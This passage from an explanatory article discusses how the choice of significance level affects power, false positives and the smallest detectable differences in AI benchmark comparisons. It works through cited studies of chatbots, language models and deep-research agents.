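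Lowering α also reduces a test's sensitivity only slightly in a study this large. Esposito and colleagues found 157,700 candidate projects. Even 3,000 projects in each group would give a t-test 80% power to detect a difference of 0.09 standard deviations at α = 0.01, compared with 0.07 at α = 0.05, and both differences are tiny. On a benchmark with ten or seventy items, the same change in α raises the detectable difference much more.

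### How many significant results are real

The argument from small samples concerns a different quantity, the share of significant results that reflect real differences. Suppose that a team makes many comparisons and that a proportion π of them involve a real difference. The test detects a share of these equal to its power, which produces π × power true findings per comparison. The remaining 1 − π have no difference, and the test declares one anyway with probability α. Therefore

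share of true findings = π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × α)

For example, if 100 of 1,000 comparisons involve a real difference, a test with 50% power at α = 0.05 finds 50 of them. It also gives 45 false positives among the other 900, so only 53% of the significant results reflect real differences.

Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the false positives to 9, but it also reduces the power from 50% to 27%. The team would then have 27 true findings and 9 false ones, so 75% of the significant results would be real.

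The next table repeats the calculation for other values, using two-sided tests and treating the test statistic as approximately normal. In the last two columns, the first figure is for α = 0.05 and the second is for α = 0.01.

| Power at 0.05 | Power at 0.01 | Share real if π = 10% | Share real if π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 59% | 64%, 87% | 94%, 98% |
| 50% | 27% | 53%, 75% | 91%, 96% |
| 20% | 7% | 31%, 44% | 80%, 88% |

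The share falls from row to row, which is why significant results from small benchmarks should be distrusted. Lowering α raises the share in every row, because α falls by a factor of five and power by a smaller factor. In the bottom row, however, the team would find only 7 of every 100 real differences, and with π = 10% most of its significant results would still be false. Adding items works better. Raising the power from 20% to 80% at α = 0.05 increases the share from 31% to 64%, but it takes about six times as many items.

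The value of π depends on what the team is comparing. Most of fifty small changes to a prompt's wording probably do very little, while a real difference between a new model and one from two years earlier is almost certain. Two different models are rarely exactly equal, so a false positive in practice often means a negligible difference or one in the wrong direction. The formula ignores these cases by treating every difference as either real or zero.

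### Whether 0.01 balances the two errors

The same numbers can test the claim that 0.01 gives a good balance between the two types of error. Consider 1,000 comparisons with 80% power at α = 0.05:

| | Real differences missed by lowering α | False positives avoided |
|---|---|---|
| π = 10% | 21 | 36 |
| π = 50% | 105 | 20 |

With π = 10%, lowering α is worthwhile if a false positive does more than 0.6 times as much harm as a true finding does good. With π = 50%, the harm has to be more than five times the good. An engineer choosing between two prompts that cost the same to run loses little from a false positive, because either prompt would do. A false positive is much more serious when a company relies on it to replace a safe system with a riskier one.

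Esposito and colleagues cite a paper on choosing α by weighing harms and benefits, but in their plan they don't estimate the power of the tests or how serious a false positive or false negative would be. Without these estimates, they have no basis for saying that 0.01 balances the two errors better than 0.05 or 0.02.

### What 0.01 does to ten items

The exact signed-rank test needs at least eight non-zero differences to reach significance at 0.01, so it may be unable to do so on very small benchmarks. With ten, the result is significant at 0.05 if the smaller rank sum is 8 or less, and at 0.01 if it is 3 or less. For agents A and B, the smaller rank sum is exactly 3. The result is still significant at 0.01 if B scores below A only on the items with the two smallest differences, but not if B does so on the items with the smallest and third smallest, which give a rank sum of 4.

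Correcting for all 45 pairs among ten agents at α = 0.05 raises the minimum to 11 non-zero differences, and also lowering α to 0.01 raises it to 14. Under a flat 0.01, the minimum stays at eight however many agents are in the study, because the threshold does not adapt to the number of tests.

These minimums are calculated for the case where one agent wins every item, so they don't show the chance of detecting a typical difference. Suppose B's true average lead over A is the observed 6.9 points, and the differences are normally distributed with the observed standard deviation of 8.88. A paired t-test on ten items would then detect the lead about 59% of the time at α = 0.05 and about 29% at α = 0.01.

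Among the three agents, the choice of rule changes the result only for the comparison of A and B. Their difference is significant at an uncorrected threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.0098) and under Holm's procedure at α = 0.05 (adjusted p = 0.0195), but not under Holm's procedure at α = 0.01, which limits the family-wise error rate to 1%.

### The case for a lower default

The best-known proposal for a stricter default came from 72 researchers, who wanted to replace 0.05 with 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. They based their case partly on the calculation above. If one tested hypothesis in eleven is true, a third of significant results at 0.05 are false positives even with perfect power, compared with about 5% at 0.005.

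They also argue that a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Under fairly general assumptions, the Bayes factor in favour of a difference is at most 1/(−e × p × ln p), where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. The limit is 2.5 for p = 0.05, 8 for p = 0.01 and 14 for p = 0.005. If a difference was unlikely before the test, a factor of 2.5 leaves it unlikely.

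The third argument comes from attempts to repeat published psychology experiments. *Justify your alpha* (Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that 49% of the original findings with p-values below 0.005 (23 of 47) were significant at the 0.05 level when repeated, compared with 24% of those with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05 (11 of 45).

### The case for justifying α in each study

Lakens and colleagues agree that a p-value near 0.05 is weak evidence and that researchers should not use 0.05 everywhere, but they reject 0.005 as equally arbitrary. They note that the difference between the two replication rates has a p-value of 0.015, which is only "suggestive" by the proposal's own standard. Researchers who try several analyses until one gives a p-value below 0.05 also produce many p-values just under that threshold. Such findings may replicate badly because of this practice, even if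 the threshold is reasonable.

Their strongest objection is that the calculation needs π, the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and nobody has representative data on it. It is also unclear whether to count all hypotheses tested in science, only those in one field or only those tested by one researcher. The same problem arises in AI evaluation, where nobody knows what share of prompt changes make a real difference.

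A lower threshold also requires more data. Compared with α = 0.05, keeping 80% power takes 49% more data at α = 0.01 and about 70% more at α = 0.005. If the budget is fixed, this leaves less for replications, which are already rare. As long as journals and readers favour significant results, a stricter threshold further exaggerates published differences. If a test has 20% power at α = 0.05, an estimate must be at least 1.8 times the true difference to be significant at that threshold, and at least 2.3 times at α = 0.01.

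Lakens and colleagues want researchers to choose α before collecting the data, explain the choice, and stop using the label "statistically significant". They also correct a common analogy to genetics, where researchers use very low thresholds only to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% across a huge number of tests. Those thresholds are meant to correct for multiple comparisons, not to require stronger evidence, and unlike a flat 0.01, they depend on the number of tests.

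*The quest for an optimal alpha* (Miller and Ulrich, 2019) assigns a value to each possible outcome of a study (a true finding, a false positive, a miss or a correct negative) and calculates which significance threshold gives the highest total. The total number of participants is fixed, so larger studies mean fewer studies. With the values tried, 0.005 did better than 0.05 when fewer than about 10% of the tested effects were real, and 0.05 did better when more than about 40% were. In between, the better threshold depended mainly on the value assigned to a false positive. The size of the real effects made little difference.

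The result can be very sensitive to π. In one of the paper's examples, the effect is medium-sized and a false positive does as much harm as a true finding does good. The better significance level is then 0.005 with 135 participants per study if π is 10%, but 0.05 with 70 participants if π is 15%. Few AI researchers could say whether 10% or 15% is closer to the true value of π for their own comparisons.

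Miller and Ulrich's exact cut-offs don't carry over to AI benchmarks, because their analysis lets the researcher choose the sample size, and someone using an existing benchmark usually cannot add items. Their main conclusion still applies, because any argument for a particular α needs at least a rough estimate of π and of how much harm a false positive would do.

### Keeping 0.05 and accepting the risk

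In *Using the SOCIO Chatbot for UML Modelling*, Ren, Castro and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach from Esposito and colleagues. They asked 44 teams of three students to draw one software diagram with the SOCIO chatbot and another with Creately, an online drawing tool. They compared the tools on nine measures, including time, satisfaction and several aspects of diagram quality.

Bonferroni's correction would have lowered the threshold to 0.05/9 = 0.0056. Ren and colleagues calculated that the tests would then miss a real difference more than 60% of the time on four of the measures, and more often than at 0.05 on the others. They kept α at 0.05 and accepted a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of at least one false positive if the tools were equally good.

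This is a reasonable choice for an early study whose findings others will test again, and they stated the risk openly. But the risk is higher than 37%. Their power analysis had called for 50 teams, so they also counted results with p-values below 0.1. Six of the nine measures met this threshold, three of them with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1. For nine independent tests at 0.1, the probability of at least one false positive is 61%.

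The nine measures also amount to at most eight separate tests, because Ren and colleagues define accuracy and error so that they always add up to 1, and both have p = 0.5722. The smallest p-value was 0.0169, for the time taken, so the study would have had no statistically significant results with either a significance level of 0.01 for every test or Bonferroni's correction.

### Correcting twice

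Researchers sometimes adjust their p-values for the number of tests and then compare them with 0.01. If they lowered α to 0.01 because of the number of tests, they have corrected for the same problem twice.

Khan, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) warn against setting the significance level at 0.01 on small benchmarks in *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings*. They used signed-rank tests on five measures of language to compare what human project managers said in meetings with what Llama 3.1 8B wrote in the same 199 situations. With Bonferroni's correction for five tests, a researcher can compare the original p-value with 0.05/5 = 0.01 or, equivalently, multiply it by five and compare the result with 0.05. Multiplying by five and then comparing with 0.01 requires an original p-value below 0.002 for significance.

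The mistake would have changed one of their results. The managers used proportionally more hedging and empathetic words, mostly hedges, than the model did, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.00415. The adjusted value is 0.021, which is significant at 0.05 but not at 0.01.

Combining a correction for multiple tests with α = 0.01 is appropriate when a researcher wants the probability of any false positive to be at most 1% because a false claim would have serious consequences. The researcher should then state in the paper that this is the reason for the lower α, not the number of tests.

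Isaku, Laaber and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs in the Heart of Differential Testing*, combined α = 0.01 with a procedure for the false discovery rate (FDR) but gave no reason for the lower level. They asked four language models to write test cases for software that checks cancer records in Norway against medical rules. They compared the models with the Kruskal-Wallis test, followed by Dunn's test with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. (The models worked on the same rules, so tests for paired data would have been more suitable.)

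The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure is a stricter version of Benjamini-Hochberg that controls the false discovery rate however the tests are correlated. It divides each Benjamini-Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. Four models give six pairs, so the sum is 2.45. At α = 0.01, if only one pair is significant, its p-value must be at most 0.01/(6 × 2.45) ≈ 0.0007. Bonferroni's threshold at α = 0.05 is 0.0083, about twelve times as high.

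Such a strict combination could easily hide differences on a small benchmark. Here, though, every conclusion would be the same at 0.05, because none of the 48 p-values that Isaku and colleagues report for pairs of models lies between 0.01 and 0.05.

Isaku and colleagues also required that the effect size not be negligible, and this mattered more than the significance level. Their measure of effect size is the probability that a random result from one model is higher than a random result from the other, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 when neither model tends to have higher results. They had so much data that the difference in response time between Mistral and Mixtral was significant at any plausible α (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁹), but the effect size was only 0.544, so they treated the two models as equally fast.

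### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

Before running an evaluation, a researcher can calculate the smallest true difference that the benchmark is likely to detect. Miller gives the formula by rearranging the one for the required number of items:

δ = (z(α) + z(power)) × √(Var(A − B)/n)

Here z(α) is 1.96 for α = 0.05 and 2.58 for α = 0.01, and z(power) is 0.84 for 80% power. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 therefore makes the smallest detectable difference 22% larger.

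The table applies this to one of Miller's examples, in which items are scored pass/fail, every level of difficulty is equally common, and the two models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5. The entries are in percentage points and assume 80% power.

| Items | One answer per item, α = 0.05 | One answer per item, α = 0.01 | Ten answers per item, α = 0.05 | Ten answers per item, α = 0.01 |
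|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33 | 40 | 17 | 21 |
| 70 | 22 | 26 | 11 | 14 |
| 200 | 13 | 16 | 7 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

(Miller's own figures for 198 questions at α = 0.05 are 13.2 and 7.5 points. The second is slightly higher than here because it uses the variance of 1/9 instead of 1/12.)

Averaging ten answers per item almost halves the smallest detectable difference in this example, which more than offsets the effect of a stricter α. A team with only 70 items and a strict threshold can therefore recover the lost power by running each item several times and averaging the answers before testing.

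### Three research agents on seventy prompts

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested three agents on the same 70 management-consulting tasks: OpenAI's o3-deep-research, Claude Opus 4.6 with web search, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's deep-research agent. A response was acceptable if it passed at least 80% of the automatic checks and averaged at least 2.5, with no zeros, across an expert's five ratings on a scale from 0 to 3. o3 produced 11 acceptable responses, and Claude and Gemini produced 9 each. McNemar's test found no significant difference between any two agents (all p > 0.79).

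The formula shows that this result can rule out little. For pass/fail scores, the variance of the differences is approximately the share of discordant tasks. No task had three acceptable responses and only four had two, so between 12 and 20 tasks must have been discordant for o3 and Claude. The smallest difference the benchmark could detect with 80% power is then about 14 to 18 percentage points at α = 0.05, and 17 to 22 points at α = 0.01. These values are lower than the table's for 70 items because acceptable responses were rare.

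If one agent succeeds on 13% of tasks, another would have to succeed on at least 27% for a test on this benchmark to reliably detect the difference, even at α = 0.05. Detecting a true gap as large as the observed 2.9 points would take roughly 1,600 to 2,700 tasks at α = 0.05 and 2,400 to 4,100 at α = 0.01.

The same 70 tasks did separate two of the agents when Asthana and colleagues used a continuous score from 0 to 100, which combines the automatic checks and the ratings. On this score, o3 averaged 61.4, Gemini 52.6 and Claude 38.5. The difference between o3 and Claude was significant on the signed-rank test after Bonferroni correction (p = 0.001), and would also be significant at α = 0.01. The 14.1-point gap between Gemini and Claude was not significant, so evaluators could miss large differences on this benchmark even with the finer score.

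The choice of α changes the result only for the average of the five expert ratings. The difference between o3 and Claude was 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 3, with a corrected p-value of 0.039. If the correction covered the three pairs of agents, the uncorrected p-value was about 0.013, which is significant at 0.05 with Bonferroni's correction but not at a flat threshold of 0.01.
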